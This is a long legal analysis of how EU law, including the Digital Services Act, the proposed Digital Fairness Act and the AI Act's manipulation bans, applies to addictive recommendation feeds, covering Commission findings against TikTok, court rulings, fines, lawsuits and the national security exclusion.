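The TikTok Lite case shows how quickly this can work. TikTok launched the app in France and Spain in April 2024, with a programme giving users points for watching and liking videos. The Commission opened a case because TikTok had not assessed the risks, including addiction, before the launch, so it did not have to show that the programme had made anybody addicted. TikTok suspended the programme within days, and in August 2024 it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently.

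Even a long risk assessment can be inadequate. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's risk report for 2025. TikTok accepts in the report that seeing too much "Concentrated Content", its term for repeated videos on certain themes, can harm people's well-being even if every video complies with its rules. But it does not rate this risk separately from the others in its "Online Engagement Risks" category, which also includes extended use and dangerous challenges. It rates the whole category as medium-high risk before its safeguards and medium risk after them.

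Isola found that the lower rating relies partly on figures for videos TikTok removed under its policies on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion, TikTok's main safeguard against repetition, applies to videos that break no policy, so removal figures don't measure whether it works. TikTok also measures its user tools by how many people adopt them, but doesn't show what effect they have. Anyone can find these gaps by reading the report, without running an experiment on teenagers.

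The Commission still has to show that a risk is serious enough that a diligent platform would have assessed it properly, and words like "reasonable" and "proportionate" leave much room for dispute. Large cases are also slow. The Commission opened its main investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and took almost two years to publish its first findings on addictive design.

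### Three sets of findings against TikTok

The Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026, in February, July and November.

The February findings concerned addictive design as a whole. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, the Commission reasoned that constantly "rewarding" users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode". It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

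"Autopilot mode" is close to what the AI Act calls material distortion, because a person on autopilot is hardly making decisions. But the Commission was describing a risk that TikTok should have assessed. It did not find that any particular person had watched for longer than they otherwise would have, or that this had seriously harmed them.

The Commission said TikTok would need to change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling or limiting addictive features over time, enforcing effective breaks (including at night), and adapting its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

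The July findings concerned protections on minors' accounts. Article 28 is the DSA's main provision on minors. In guidelines on it published a year earlier, the Commission had advised platforms to give children's explicit choices priority over signals from their behaviour. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission's demands in November were very similar.

The November findings matter most for engagement ranking because they concern the ranking itself rather than features such as notifications and endless scrolling. Officials told Martin that EU regulators had never directly challenged the engagement-based recommendation system of a major social media platform. One said the investigation was addressing "a business model". The European Commission objects to the repetition it calls the "rabbit hole effect".

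The investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design helped them analyse the videos. One official said the investigators didn't need the exact algorithm. That would be a considerable advantage over a case under the manipulation ban, in which an authority might have to show what the ranker had learned to exploit. The Commission understandably keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this means outside researchers can't check how closely the tests resemble what real users see.

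The Commission wants TikTok to recommend videos based on what users say they want instead of on their behaviour, such as viewing time. In a ranker like X's, this would mean giving viewing time much less weight and treating a tap on "not interested" as an instruction instead of one signal among many.

This would probably help people who keep watching things they don't want to see, but it would help less with people who ask for what harms them. For example, a girl with an eating disorder may follow many diet accounts and tell the app she wants more. Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter also found that ranking by stated preferences removed only some of the hostility. So TikTok would still need safeguards against repetition even if it stopped counting viewing time altogether.

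TikTok disputes the November findings too, and the Commission does not seem to have reached a final decision on any of the three sets. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. X was fined 17 months after the preliminary findings in its case, and the amount was a tiny fraction of $11 billion.

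### What about Meta?

The Commission has been investigating Facebook and Instagram since May 2024 over similar concerns, including whether their algorithms encourage addictive behaviour in children and lead them into rabbit holes. Officials described the November findings against TikTok as the first of their kind, which would mean the Commission had not yet made equivalent findings about Meta's ranking. It has also made findings against Meta on other subjects, such as dark patterns in the company's tools for reporting illegal content (October 2025) and scam advertisements (2026).

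Officials acknowledged to Martin that other platforms also push users into rabbit holes. They said they were "looking more widely beyond TikTok" but would not say where. The TikTok case will probably set the standard for the other platforms, since most large feeds learn from viewing time in much the same way.

### Courts on the switch that turns off profiling

Two national courts have ruled on how easy it must be for people to use a feed that isn't based on profiling. Neither court had to decide whether the normal feed was harmful.

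In Germany, the Bavarian consumer association sued TikTok over its website, and the Higher Regional Court of Bamberg ruled in the association's favour on 18 March 2026. TikTok offered a feed without personalisation, but to find it, users had to right-click on a video, choose "manage feeds" and switch off a setting that was on by default. The more obvious menu, behind three dots in the corner of the video, offered automatic scrolling, "not interested" and a report button, but not this option.

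Under Article 27, the option must be directly and easily accessible from the place where the recommendations appear. OLG Bamberg found it directly accessible, because users could reach it from any video, but not easily accessible. The court reasoned that an average user who wants to change something will click on the three dots. Finding "not interested" there makes them even less likely to look for a second menu, since that button also influences the feed. The court added that the three-dot menu had only three entries, so a fourth would hardly overload it. Heise online's *Higher Regional Court of Bamberg* reports that TikTok's right-click menu appeared in only one of the three browsers its editors tried.

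TikTok had argued that only the Commission could enforce Article 38 against a very large platform, and that the article protected the market rather than consumers. The court rejected both arguments. The DSA gives the Commission priority over national authorities, but it also lets users claim damages, so public supervision can't exclude private lawsuits altogether. A rule that lets people refuse profiling protects consumers, even if it also serves other purposes.

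The court ordered TikTok to stop offering the option in this way, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also found that TikTok's process for reporting illegal content was not user-friendly. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because no German case law existed on these questions. In April, *TikTok appeals German ruling on recommender system under EU Digital Services Act* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that TikTok had appealed.

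In the Netherlands, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram let users select a timeline without profiling but returned to the profiled one when a user closed the app or moved to another section. In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court held that this was a prohibited dark pattern. It ordered Meta to make the choice permanent for Dutch users and easier to find, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

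A claim is much simpler when the law prescribes a specific feature. In both cases, the claimants could prove most of their claim with screenshots. But a better switch only helps people who look for it, and someone who can't stop scrolling may not open the settings.

### Consumer law and data protection law

The UCPD applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, whatever its size and wherever it is based. It can therefore apply to a small video app that has no duty to assess systemic risks. Its main limitation for feeds is that it protects "transactional decisions", and people scroll for hours without buying anything. However, the term has come to include a decision to continue using a service. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of several interpretations that the Commission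 now wants to write into law. If this interpretation is right, an authority could challenge a feed under consumer law for keeping people watching, without proving that the feed caused them significant harm.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, governs the personal data that a personalised recommender system needs. A platform must have a legal basis for using people's viewing history, and it can't establish one merely by claiming that its contract with the user requires personalisation. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice doubted that personalised content was necessary for running a social network. The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data such as health data, which may include a system's inference that somebody is depressed.

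Those rules could make it unlawful to build a feed on that inference, even if the feed harmed no one. But they don't address everything that makes a feed hard to leave. If a user validly consents to personalisation, the platform may process the data, and the GDPR places fewer limits on the order in which it shows the videos.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission published its official proposal for the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November 2026. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) with a regulation, which applies directly in every Member State, and add rules in areas including dark patterns, addictive design and personalisation. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the KIDS Act, a proposal on children's online safety that the Commission published in September, are the first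 EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

Article 10 would prohibit interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Its wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but it would apply to every trader with an online interface. A blacklist would ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeatedly asking people to reverse a decision. The Commission could extend that list without a new law.

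Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) gives autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI as examples. Companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default for everyone but decided against it, partly over concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience.

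Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign network European Digital Rights, finds that reasoning hard to accept. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent preferred an opt-in. The article also warns that companies could repeat what they did with cookie banners, when they made refusing so tedious that people blamed the privacy rules.

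The evidence on self-control gives some support to both sides. Most people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment used the screen-time limits they were offered, so controls can be worth having, but they had help setting them up. A platform that earns money from every extra minute has no reason to provide that help, and far fewer people would probably use controls they had to find themselves.

The proposal is more favourable to users than the AI Act's bans in two ways. The Commission estimates that the new rules could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of their lost time, which the bans don't count as a harm. The proposal also covers more kinds of vulnerability. Besides age, disability and credulity, it includes a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". This could protect a recently bereaved adult, who would fit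 none of the categories in the exploitation ban.

The proposal gives consumers less protection from advertising. Article 12 would prohibit advertisements based on profiling if the trader uses sensitive data or is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission had favoured a broader ban in its impact assessment, covering personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include it. That ban might have protected Carla, the borrower who is shown loan advertisements by a platform because she is deep in debt.

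The KIDS Act would regulate ranking more directly. According to Martin, platforms could no longer choose children's recommendations based solely on engagement signals. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. Because of the word "solely", a platform could ask children once which subjects they liked, give their answers a small weight, and claim to comply, though its feed would hardly change.

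Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions on the Digital Fairness Act when the Commission published it, and they may change it considerably. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force. The Commission could then investigate infringements that are widespread across the EU and impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, much as it can under the DSA.

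### Do these rules make the bans redundant?

For very large platforms, there is a fairly strong argument that the Digital Services Act (DSA) already covers any feed the AI Act would ban. A feed that met every condition of either ban would almost certainly also pose a risk to people's well-being that the DSA requires the platform to assess and reduce. The Commission can prove a breach of the DSA with less evidence, and it can demand changes to the design of the service. It seems to have little reason to prove manipulation and significant harm as well, unless it wants to establish a principle.

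The argument is much weaker for other companies. A social network with five million users in the EU has no duty to assess systemic risks. The DSA's rules for online platforms don't cover a lender's own app or the game that releases a rare prize just as a child is about to stop playing, because neither spreads users' posts to the public. Both bans can apply to all three. They can also apply to a software firm that sells a manipulative ranking tool to hundreds of shops, since the AI Act binds providers as well as deployers. Under the DSA, an authority would have to deal with the platforms that use the tool, and many of its buyers might not be platforms.

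Consumer law fills some of this gap, because the lender and the game company are both traders. The Digital Fairness Act would fill more of it. But consumer law protects people in their dealings with businesses, so it would be of little use against a political party that used a manipulative AI system on voters. The AI Act's manipulation ban also covers decisions outside commerce.

The bans also differ from the DSA in their legal effect. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require a platform to manage risk but allow some to remain. TikTok rated its own remaining risk as medium, which isn't in itself a breach if the assessment is sound and the safeguards are reasonable, proportionate and effective. Article 5 of the AI Act has no such allowance. If a system meets all the conditions of a ban, the company may not sell or use it, even if its paperwork is good and the alternative is expensive.

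This difference is clearer in theory than in practice, because reasonable precautions can keep a system outside the bans by making significant harm less likely. The Commission can also use the DSA to demand changes so extensive that little of the original feed would remain. The bans matter most when a company has met its procedural duties but its system still exploits people, or when the company never had those duties.

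## Who enforces the bans, and against whom so far?

No authority seems to have fined anyone under either ban, and no court seems to have ruled that an AI system breaks one. This is partly because the Act's procedures for complaints and investigations only took effect on 2 August 2026, although the bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules on fines since August 2025. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first test of the new powers concerned incidents at AI laboratories, not feeds.

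### Who supervises which system?

The Act originally left supervision of most AI systems, including most feeds, to national market surveillance authorities. The amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, gave the AI Office sole supervision of any AI system that is built into a very large online platform or search engine, or that is itself such a service. The office has had these powers since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

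The AI Office is part of the Commission. Article 3(47) of the Act, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), treats the two as the same body. The Commission therefore enforces both the DSA and the AI Act's bans against TikTok and Instagram.

| AI system | Who supervises it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Feed of a very large online platform | AI Office |
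| Chatbot that a company builds on its own general-purpose model | AI Office, with some exceptions |
| Feed of a smaller social network | Usually a national authority |
| Children's game with personalised rewards | Usually a national authority |

The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. For example, an outside lender might use a platform's AI advertising tool to find people in debt. If the lender counts as a deployer, a national authority would investigate the lender and the AI Office would investigate the platform, over the same advertisements.

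There seems to be no reliable count of how many Member States have an authority that can investigate a complaint. They had to designate one by 2 August 2025, but the European Parliament and Council cite the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. An authority that has been formally designated may still lack staff.

### A complaint about a game

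Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be a user or a victim. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act gives the complainant no right to a decision.

Suppose a father in Portugal complains about a Swedish company's game that releases a rare prize whenever his daughter is about to stop playing. The Portuguese authority can investigate because the game is available in Portugal. Under the EU's general law on market surveillance, the authority can demand documents and technical data, inspect premises without warning, and obtain a product under a cover identity, so officials could play the game while posing as a child.

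The Act also gives authorities full access to training data and, under strict conditions, source code, but only for high-risk systems. For a game or feed that isn't high-risk, the Portuguese authority would have to rely on its general power to demand the data and software access it needs to check compliance.

If the authority finds a breach, Articles 79 and 81 set out what happens next:

1. The authority orders the company to correct the game or withdraw it, within 15 working days at most. If the problem extends beyond Portugal, it also informs the Commission and the other Member States.
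2. If the company does not comply, the authority provisionally restricts or bans the game in Portugal and notifies the Commission and the other Member States.
3. They have 30 days to object, instead of the three months that apply to other breaches of the Act. If nobody objects, the Portuguese measure counts as justified and authorities elsewhere must restrict the game too.
4. If another authority objects, or the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission consults the authority and the company. It must decide within 60 days of the notification whether the measure was justified.

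(Article 80, which comes between them, deals with providers that wrongly classify a system as not high-risk, so it would not matter here.)

The shorter deadlines start only once the Portuguese authority has notified its measure. Proving that the game exploits the girl's age and is likely to cause significant harm could take far longer than all four steps.

### A complaint about a very large platform

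If the father complains about TikTok's feed instead, the Portuguese authority can't take the case itself. It can send the AI Office a reasoned request that names the company, describes the facts and explains why it suspects a breach. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. The AI Office can also open a case based on the father's complaint or on its own initiative.

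The AI Office can ask a company for information through a "simple request" or a formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. It has to reply to a formal decision. The office can also order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how it works, and to preserve data that might serve as evidence. Unlike the Act's rules on training data and source code, this power isn't limited to high-risk systems. The AI Office could use it to obtain results from TikTok's past experiments on young users, which would be more useful than the code alone.

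Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the investigation is necessary.

The AI Office must send a company preliminary findings and explain what changes it is considering before it decides that the company has broken the law. The company can see the file, apart from confidential material, and respond. It can also offer commitments, for example to stop using viewing time in children's feeds. The AI Office may make these commitments binding and close the case without finding a breach. That could change a feed fairly quickly, but would not settle whether the feed had been illegal.

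Otherwise, the AI Office can order changes, impose a fine, or both. It must publish its decision. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### How large can the fine be?

For most companies, the maximum fine for breaking either ban is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky gives the same ceiling for the bans added in December 2026. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the calculation is:

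AI Act maximum = 7% × €20 billion = €1.4 billion

DSA maximum = 6% × €20 billion = €1.2 billion

The AI Act's ceiling is €200 million higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts.

| Company | AI Act maximum | DSA maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover of €20 billion | €1.4 billion | €1.2 billion |
| Turnover of €100 million, 500 employees | €35 million | €6 million |
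| Turnover of €20 million, 100 employees | €1.4 million | €1.2 million |

The middle company could be fined over a third of its annual turnover. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended the "whichever is lower" rule to companies slightly larger than SMEs, but only for less serious breaches, which do not include breaches of Article 5.

The amending law also has a drafting problem. It lets the AI Office impose penalties under paragraphs 3 to 7 of Article 99, and paragraph 3 contains the 7 per cent ceiling for banned practices. But it then subjects infringements of "any applicable provision" to the fines in paragraph 4, where the ceiling is only 3 per cent. A platform might argue that the lower ceiling therefore applies to banned practices, which would cut the maximum for the company with €20 billion to €600 million. The argument is weak, because the reference to paragraph 3 would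 be pointless if the AI Office could never use it for Article 5.

The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until a company obeys an order. For the same company, that is about €2.7 million a day.

These are maximums, and the actual fine depends on factors such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether it was intentional. Under Recital 32 of the amending law, authorities should take earlier fines for the same conduct into account so that the total stays proportionate. The Commission therefore can't simply add the two laws' maximums and demand €2.6 billion for the same feed.

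### SOMI's cases against TikTok and X

The Commission says in its Guidelines that the bans have direct effect, so private claimants can rely on them in national courts and ask for injunctions without waiting for the authorities to act. The Dutch foundation SOMI did so within days, in its four German actions against TikTok and X.

Spirit Legal's *Class Actions Filed Against TikTok and X in Germany* (2025), a press release from SOMI's lawyers, contains the clearest known argument that a feed breaks Article 5. The lawyers accuse TikTok of deliberately manipulating young users, exploiting behavioural psychology to keep them engaged, and personalising recommendations with intimate data in a way that endangers children's mental health. They conclude that this design "falls under the new prohibition". They also accuse X of violating the AI Act, but much less specifically, and their main complaints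 about X concern data breaches and the use of sensitive data for recommendations.

The lawyers want €500 to €2,000 for each TikTok user. The highest amount is for users under 21, according to Leaders League's *TikTok and X are facing groundbreaking German class actions* (2025). The lawyers estimate that TikTok has about 20 million users in Germany. If all of them joined, the claim would be worth €10 billion to €40 billion, but it will be worth much less in practice because users have to register.

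The press release names the techniques but doesn't describe evidence that the ranking caused significant harm. Conduct before 2 February 2025 can't breach Article 5, so claims for earlier use of TikTok have to rest on other laws. That date matters less for an injunction, which concerns what the feed does now.

TikTok could also argue that SOMI sued too early to bring AI Act claims under the EU directive on representative actions. As MediaLaws explains, the directive lets organisations such as SOMI seek both injunctions and compensation for consumers. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the laws that the directive covers, but under the 2026 amending law, Article 110 has applied only since 27 July 2026. German law may allow broader actions than the directive requires, so TikTok's argument might fail.

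The only known judgment that seems to come from these four actions is the Berlin Court of Appeal's dismissal of a collective claim against X on 30 April 2026. Gibson Dunn identifies the claimant only as a Dutch consumer organisation, but the claimant's demand for at least €750 per user matches SOMI's. The claim concerned X's tracking of users for personalised content and advertising, and a software bug that allegedly let outsiders link accounts to phone numbers or email addresses.

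German law allows a collective damages action only if the claims are essentially of the same kind. A court first decides the common questions, and an administrator then pays everyone who can produce the required proof, without examining how each person suffered. The Berlin court held that data protection damages don't fit this procedure because they depend on factors such as how sensitive the data were, whether the person felt fear or distress, how long and intensively they used the platform and, for minors, their age and maturity. The court also refused to assume an average user or award everyone a minimum sum.

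The court did not address whether X's feed is manipulative. But its reasoning would be a serious problem for a collective damages claim under Article 5, because the harm a feed does depends on many of the same factors. For example, a girl who lost months of sleep can hardly claim the same amount as a boy who watched football clips for ten minutes a day. An injunction avoids this problem, since a court can order a company to change its feed without calculating anybody's damages.

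The claimant could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Courts in other countries may be more receptive. Gibson Dunn notes that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal accepted collective claims for similar damages in 2025.

The TikTok actions were still pending when Leaders League reported on them in July 2025, and there seems to have been no judgment since. TikTok might argue that only the AI Office may enforce the bans against it, but Article 85 leaves other legal remedies intact. The Higher Regional Court of Bamberg also rejected a similar argument under the DSA, in the ruling that TikTok has appealed.

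### Other lawsuits and regulators

SOMI has since sued other companies. In February 2026, it sued Meta in Germany over the use of Facebook and Instagram data to train AI and over the "addictive design" of Meta's chatbot. MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026) lists only the GDPR, the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition law for the largest platforms) as the laws Meta allegedly broke. Article 5 is not on the list, though it might seem an obvious fit because the Guidelines give companion chatbots as an example of psychological harm.

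The action against Snapchat in the Netherlands is a better candidate. SOMI served the writ on 5 June 2026, and it covers addictive design, advertising and harmful content (SOMI, 2026). MLex's *Snapchat faces Dutch class action over online safety, data concerns* (2026) reports that SOMI alleges a breach of the EU's AI rules, but doesn't specify Article 5.

Several other cases make similar accusations but have no clear link to the AI Act. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social media companies face lawsuits over alleged mental health and safety harms* lists a SOMI action against Meta in Denmark and two cases by French families against TikTok. The second French complaint, from May 2026, accuses TikTok of exploiting minors' vulnerability, which sounds like the exploitation ban. In Italy, the parents' group MOIGE wants Meta and TikTok to remove potentially manipulative algorithms and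 adopt stronger age checks. The first hearing was in Milan on 14 May 2026, according to Reuters' *Italy parents’ group faces Meta, TikTok in Milan court* (2026).

Regulators, including Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, have so far mostly explained the bans. The Dutch data protection authority asked the public in 2024 how it should interpret the two bans. In February 2025 it warned that popular companion and therapy chatbots could harm vulnerable users. The authority did not accuse any company of breaking Article 5 in either case, though this work may help a later investigation. No regulator seems to have publicly opened an Article 5 investigation into a feed.

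### Why enforcement is difficult

A private claimant would struggle to get the evidence, because the platform holds most of it and German courts order much less disclosure than American ones. Even access to public data can require a lawsuit. In November 2025, a research group asked X for data from the start of 2026, according to the judgment published by Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026), a German civil liberties organisation. The Berlin Court of Appeal ruled for the researchers on 17 February, less than two months before the Hungarian election they wanted to study. Kiprinform's *German appeals court orders X to share Hungary election data* (2026) describes the data as publicly available information, such as the reach of posts. Such data wouldn't reveal what X's ranker had learned about a user's weaknesses.

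The AI Office can demand internal evidence, but a rule meant to protect companies limits its use of evidence from other cases. The Commission already has internal TikTok documents from its DSA investigation. Under recital 32 of the amending law, it may use information from a DSA case to enforce the AI Act, or vice versa, only if the company agrees, and TikTok has little reason to. The AI Office could presumably request the same documents again under the AI Act, but that would take time and give TikTok another chance to dispute the request.

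Recital 32 also makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for AI systems in very large platforms. The AI Office can still investigate a breach of Article 5, but the officials who enforce the DSA will usually examine a feed first. They may ask the AI Office whether a ban applies, so the first official opinion on a particular feed could be an internal document in a DSA case.

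Staffing also limits enforcement. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people just before it gained the power to demand access to the most advanced AI models. The AI Office has other staff, but it now has to supervise those models as well as the largest platforms. The amending law requires that the office receive adequate resources but doesn't specify an amount.

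The Commission has time to finish its DSA case against TikTok, see whether the changes work, and open an AI Act case only if they don't. It can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement ends, so that period hasn't begun for a feed that is still breaking the law.

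## Does public security excuse manipulative AI?

Neither ban contains an exception for public security, so the police must obey both, just as a social network must. But the AI Act, including Article 5, does not apply to national security, so an intelligence service can use a manipulative system that the Act would forbid the police to use.

### What the exclusion covers

The national security exclusion in Article 2(3) removes AI systems from the Act if they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or ...". It depends on the purpose, regardless of who pursues it. According to the European Commission's Guidelines, a private contractor working for an intelligence agency can benefit from the exclusion, while an army can't if it uses its system for something else, such as humanitarian work.

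The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A company that offers the same software to the police and to an intelligence agency is selling what the Commission calls a "dual use" system, and has to comply with the Act. The agency may still use that software for national security without following the Act, because the exclusion applies "where and in so far" as the purpose is excluded (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*).

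| Use of an AI system | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Police look for drug dealers | Yes |
| An intelligence agency looks for foreign spies | No |
| A contractor looks for foreign spies on the agency's behalf | No |
| A company sells one system for both purposes | Yes, to the company and the police, but not to the agency's use |
| Rescue workers borrow a military system after a flood | Yes, to the rescue work |

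The Commission's 2021 draft excluded only military purposes from the Act. ECNL (2022), a non-profit that works on civil society's legal rights, asked whether this included activities such as peacekeeping, conflict prevention and helping other countries fight terrorism. The final Act also excludes defence and national security purposes. The recital that explains the exclusion (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*) also refers to the EU's common defence policy, which includes peacekeeping missions. The exclusion therefore probably covers the activities ECNL asked about.

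### What counts as national security?

The Act doesn't define national security, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has defined it in cases about phone and internet data. In the leading case, *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020), national security means "protecting the essential functions of the State" and the fundamental interests of society. It includes preventing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures.

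The court distinguished such threats from the general risk of tensions and disturbances, even serious ones, which it treated as public security. A plot to blow up a parliament threatens national security, but a gang that robs pensioners threatens only public security. In other cases the Commission cites, the court held that road safety and the administration of justice are not national security either.

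Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that the line between national security and public security is hard to draw in practice. EU law defines public security in very similar terms to national security, including threats to the functioning of institutions. The difference is largely that a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while the risk to public security is general and permanent. A developer selling a system can't know which kind of threat its customers will face two years later. This is a problem for counter-terrorism software, but much less of one for a system that a police force buys for ordinary investigations.

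A government can't settle the question simply by invoking national security. In *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs*, a 2020 CJEU case, a campaign group challenged British rules that made telecoms companies hand over bulk data to the intelligence agencies. The British government and eight others argued that EU privacy law did not apply, because the EU treaties leave national security to the Member States. The court held that the "mere fact" that a measure protects national security doesn't make EU law inapplicable, and that the law forbade general and indiscriminate transfers of this kind.

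Verfassungsblog concludes that Article 2(3) contradicts these judgments because the AI Act extends to private companies an exemption that the court reserved for the state's own activities. But the court's reasoning makes this doubtful. The CJEU was interpreting a directive that excludes "activities of the State". It contrasted this with an older data protection law that excluded security operations regardless of who carried them out, and accepted that the older wording could cover companies. The AI Act's exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", which is much closer to the older law. The court will therefore probably accept that contractors can benefit from the exclusion, and examine whether their purpose was exclusively national security.

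### Why the police, Europol and Frontex stay inside the Act

The Act's definition of law enforcement includes protecting against threats to public security. The European Commission concludes that the Act applies whenever the police use AI for such purposes. Article 5 supports this because its ban on live facial recognition has detailed exceptions for the police, which they wouldn't need if the Act didn't apply to them.

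The Commission also says that the Act covers Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency. This fits the treaties, which reserve national security to the Member States. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the Act against EU agencies and can fine them up to €1.5 million for breaking a ban, far less than the maximum fine for a large company.

Each Member State decides whether and how far authorities can fine its public bodies, including national police forces. A force that broke the manipulation ban might therefore pay a large fine in one country and nothing in another, though the system would be illegal in both.

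### What Article 46 allows

Article 46 mentions public security, which is probably why people sometimes think public security can override the bans. The article, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 46*, lets a market surveillance authority allow a high-risk system onto the market before it has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. The authority needs "exceptional reasons of public security" or another listed reason, such as protecting people's lives and health. The permission is temporary, and the company must complete the assessment without undue delay.

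After an earthquake, for example, a rescue service might want to use a new AI system that decides which emergency calls to answer first. Article 46 could let the service start using it before the paperwork is complete. In urgent cases, the police and civil protection authorities can start first and request permission afterwards, but if permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard the results. The Commission can review a permission, and if it considers the permission unjustified, the national authority must withdraw it, according to paragraph 6 in the text published by the consultancy DATUREX.

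Article 46 waives only the prior assessment, not the bans in Article 5, and passing an assessment would not make a banned system legal. If the rescue service's system manipulated callers in a way that met the conditions of a ban, the earthquake would not excuse it. Article 46 is also irrelevant to most feeds, since they are not on the high-risk list. Even for systems on that list, it will have little effect until 2 December 2027, because the European Parliament and Council postponed the main duties for them until then.

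### A police chatbot that poses as a teenager

Suppose the police run a chatbot called Mia, which claims to be 14, to catch adults who approach children for sex. A man writes to Mia, suggests a meeting and finds officers waiting for him. The Act applies to this use of the chatbot because it is policing.

Mia clearly uses a deceptive technique. The Commission says that impersonation can show an objective of distorting behaviour if it actually deceives someone, because that person can't make an informed decision about whom they are dealing with. The remaining question is whether Mia causes the kind of harm the ban is meant to prevent. Prison is a severe consequence, but if the man was already looking for a child to abuse, a court is unlikely to count lawful punishment for his crime as that kind of harm. The Act doesn't expressly say this, so the police have to rely on a sensible interpretation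 rather than an exception.

The result could be different if Mia pestered a man who had shown no interest in children, and flattered and pressured him for weeks until he agreed to meet. He would then have made a decision he would not otherwise have made, with serious consequences for him. If the chatbot exploited an intellectual disability, the exploitation ban might fit even better. Prosecuting him would be difficult even without the ban, because the European Court of Human Rights held in *Teixeira de Castro v Portugal* (1998) that a trial is unfair if the police incited the crime. The ban would also prohibit the police from using the system at all, even if nobody is ever prosecuted.

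Other parts of the Act allow for undercover work. Article 50 exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting crime from the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. According to recital 13 of the amending law, the ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material also lets authorities generate such material to investigate crime if national law gives them a defence. The manipulation ban has no similar provision, so in theory the police could lawfully generate a picture for Mia to send and still break the manipulation ban through the messages sent with it.

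### A recommender that steers users away from extremism

Suppose an interior ministry pays a video platform to detect users who watch neo-Nazi videos and recommend interviews with former neo-Nazis instead. The Act very probably applies, because the software's purpose is hardly "exclusively" national security. The platform would be running it as part of a commercial feed, and although the ministry might argue that preventing terrorism is national security, a general programme against radicalisation looks more like crime prevention.

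The bans probably don't prohibit the system, though. If the platform tells users who is behind the recommendations and lets them turn them off, the system comes close to lawful persuasion. Even if the recommendations were covert, an interview with a former neo-Nazi is unlikely to cause anyone significant harm. The Guidelines use similar reasoning to conclude that the bans don't cover a chatbot that subliminally helps people stop smoking.

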